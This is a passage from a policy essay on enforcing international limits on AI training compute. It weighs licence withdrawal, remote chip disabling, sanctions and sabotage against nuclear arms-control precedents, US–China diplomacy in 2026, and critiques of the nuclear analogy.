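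Many chips would also get through. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a legal alternative push users towards smugglers, foreign providers and unmonitored computers. He writes that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would leave fewer of those users unmonitored, though he argues for openly available models with safeguards built into the chips. A country under penalty could similarly keep enough supervised computing for its hospitals, which would make the cut-off easier to sustain and leave smugglers with fewer customers.

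**Withdrawing licences.** A regulator can withdraw a data centre's operating licence within a day, and an operator that depends on banks, electricity and ordinary customers would find it hard to continue without one. This is probably the most useful penalty against a company acting without its government's approval. It does not work when the government wants the training run to continue, because it controls the regulator and the police.

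**Disabling chips remotely.** An authority would not need a switch if chips carried offline licences, since it could simply refuse to renew them. Suppose that a country has a million H100-equivalents with 30-day licences and that renewals are spread evenly over the month. On the day of the refusal, the chips would have half their allowance left on average. At 40% utilization, that is

1 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.3 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

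enough for five runs of 10²⁶ or 500 runs of 10²⁴. With daily licences, the remainder would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵. That is too little for the larger run but still enough for 17 of the smaller ones.

With daily renewal, a computer fault or a hacker could shut down a country's hospitals and banks by the next morning. Neither the American nor the Chinese armed forces would rely on chips that a rival could help to disable. China could also make chips without the feature, and so could the United States, which designs most of the others. Remote disabling might be acceptable for countries that rent or import all their computing, but it would add to their complaint that the rules bind only the weak.

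**Sanctions.** The United States and China could each veto UN sanctions against themselves, so any pressure would have to come from other governments acting together or from the other superpower. In April 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods to well over 100%, then cut them sharply in May because the tariffs were hurting both economies. Each can therefore hurt the other, but neither found it easy to keep up the pressure for even two months.

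**Sabotage.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI would face sabotage by its rivals, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps escalating to strikes on data centres. They think the fear of this could restrain every side. Rivals could act without a vote and within the 90 days. But they would have to judge a state's progress from secret intelligence, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. An inspectorate would help even if it had no power to punish, because its evidence could show that a suspected project did not exist.

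### The strongest states would have to go first

The NPT bars the five nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries obtain nuclear weapons, but does not limit their own stocks of warheads, plutonium or enriched uranium. The number of warheads worldwide rose from roughly 40,000 in 1968, when the treaty opened for signature, to about 70,000 in 1986, and none of that increase broke the treaty.

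A compute limit would at first restrict mainly the most powerful states. Most countries could not train a model above the ceiling anyway, so they would have to change little at first. The United States and China would have to stop training runs that their companies already carry out. The agreements in which the superpowers limited their own arsenals are therefore a closer precedent than the NPT.

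In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each side checked the other with its own satellites, and a joint commission heard complaints, but no outside body could rule on a violation. In 1983 American satellites discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States said the radar violated a separate 1972 treaty on missile defence. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it for five years, and the United States then left the treaty.

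The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States, Russia and China are now all seeking to upgrade their arsenals (Kimball, 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

These treaties relied on retaliation. If one side cheated, the other could leave and build more missiles too. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. He notes that the players can reach stability if they play repeatedly.

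A small example shows why speed matters. Suppose that in each round mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, a race is worth 1, and cheating on a partner who keeps the limit is worth 5. A cheat gains 2 in every round until the other side notices, then loses 2 in every round of the race that follows. Let δ be the value a government puts on the next round compared with the current one, and n the number of rounds before the other side notices. Keeping the limit is worthwhile only if

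δⁿ ≥ ½.

If the other side notices a violation after one round, a government will keep its word only if δ, the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one, is at least 0.5. If noticing takes four rounds, δ has to be at least 0.84, so only a patient government would comply.

The formula assumes that the game continues. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, whereas a large enough lead in AI might last. A government that expected to win outright would not fear retaliation. This problem was smaller for missile treaties, because a few dozen hidden missiles could not eliminate the other side's ability to strike back.

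Daley therefore considers a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set size but could still carry out those runs. A joint secretariat would compare the declarations with records of chip use. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. He thinks such a deal is most plausible when neither side is sure it could keep a lead. A government would give up much less by accepting this deal than by accepting a limit on compute, and the deal would test the inspection methods that a limit needs.

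### Thirty years without a cut-off treaty

The closest nuclear equivalent to a production limit for chips is a proposed treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for the ban in 1993. Unlike the NPT, it would bind the nuclear-weapon states as well. The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that works by consensus, agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995 but has never completed a draft.

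Pakistan has been the main obstacle since 2009 to a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, arguing that it would preserve India's larger stock. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer produce this material for weapons, but they had already built up far more than they needed and gave up little by stopping.

China could object to a freeze on chip production, as Pakistan has to a freeze on fissile material production. The United States has most of the world's existing AI computing capacity, and a freeze would preserve that lead. A ceiling on training runs would be fairer to China than a production quota, because it would apply equally to countries with many chips and countries with few. American officials would object to a common ceiling because it would make their extra chips less valuable.

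### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative research group in Virginia, says the American government is publicly committed to winning the AI race and has removed the previous administration's rules to move faster. Kluth quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". Kluth writes that Trump sees no reason to slow down because he believes the United States is slightly ahead, and that China, which is slightly behind, cannot slow down without losing.

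China was calling for international cooperation on AI well before the current alarm. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The National Institute for Public Policy regards the proposal as an attempt to build a rival to the Western AI safety institutes. The plan emphasises cooperation and shared technology, a much smaller commitment than admitting inspectors to Chinese data centres.

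Some American think tanks see common interests between the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain from exchanging research on testing and safeguards, partly because Chinese researchers may make the next breakthrough. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, urged the two governments to use their September 2026 meeting to gain time for AI control to catch up.

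After that meeting, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. The incident channel resembles the telegraph hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. It could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't require either country to stop a training run.

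AI companies have gone further than either government. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier" and for governments to cooperate globally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. Employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to do the pacing. Companies' support would make a national law easier to pass, but their promises are weaker evidence of what would happen under a treaty, because a company can change its mind when a competitor moves ahead.

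Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They still recommend preparing for it by developing ways to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other. They also recommend extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. These two aims may conflict, because China has little reason to help build a verification system if it expects the United States to negotiate only from a position of superiority.

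### Is the nuclear analogy a mistake?

Research on AI governance often draws on nuclear comparisons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval published in Russian translation, argued against the comparison on the grounds that the nuclear order has been less successful than its admirers believe and that AI is harder to control.

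The article argues that international institutions often get credit for what powerful states or domestic politics achieved. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes after heavy American pressure. Israeli air strikes destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after returning to democracy. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build the bomb regardless. *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, Digi24's account of the article, stresses that luck also helped, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

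The United States could threaten to withdraw military protection from South Korea, but no country has comparable leverage over the United States or China. If the nuclear rules held largely because of outside pressure, an AI body would lack that help with the two countries whose compute it most needed to limit.

The article's second argument is that nuclear material is easier to track than the components of AI, and that private companies develop AI faster than governments can regulate it. Like Wasil, it also raises the concern that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. The tracking argument does not apply to chips, but the speed of private companies is a more serious problem, as the delays over Iran and North Korea show.

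Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn similarly argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that comparing AI governance to nuclear non-proliferation inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, contrasts the tight custody of nuclear weapons with the AI industry, whose business model depends on spreading its products quickly and widely.

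Defenders of the comparison dispute some of these contrasts. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most proliferation crises were arguments about where that line lay, and states adopted the controls they could agree on, even when better ones existed. By that standard, governments can use a compute threshold even if it is scientifically imperfect.

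AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question staff and examine equipment would make a secret training run extremely difficult. If that is right, it answers the objection that AI cannot be monitored, but it does not explain who would stop the United States or China if inspectors caught either one breaking the rules.

In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder argues that private companies may not own nuclear weapons and an elaborate international regime governs civilian nuclear technology, yet companies that call their own AI products comparably dangerous face almost no regulation. His argument is strongest as a case for national licensing, which a government could begin without waiting for a rival. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) likewise argue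 that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, though they are more doubtful about the nuclear analogy.

Nuclear weapons have also spread less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and there are nine today. The IAEA deserves only part of the credit, but its inspections made it harder for governments to build a bomb unnoticed. Preventing most violations was valuable because every additional nuclear arsenal adds to the danger, but a compute limit would achieve much less if it held everywhere except in the country with the most chips.
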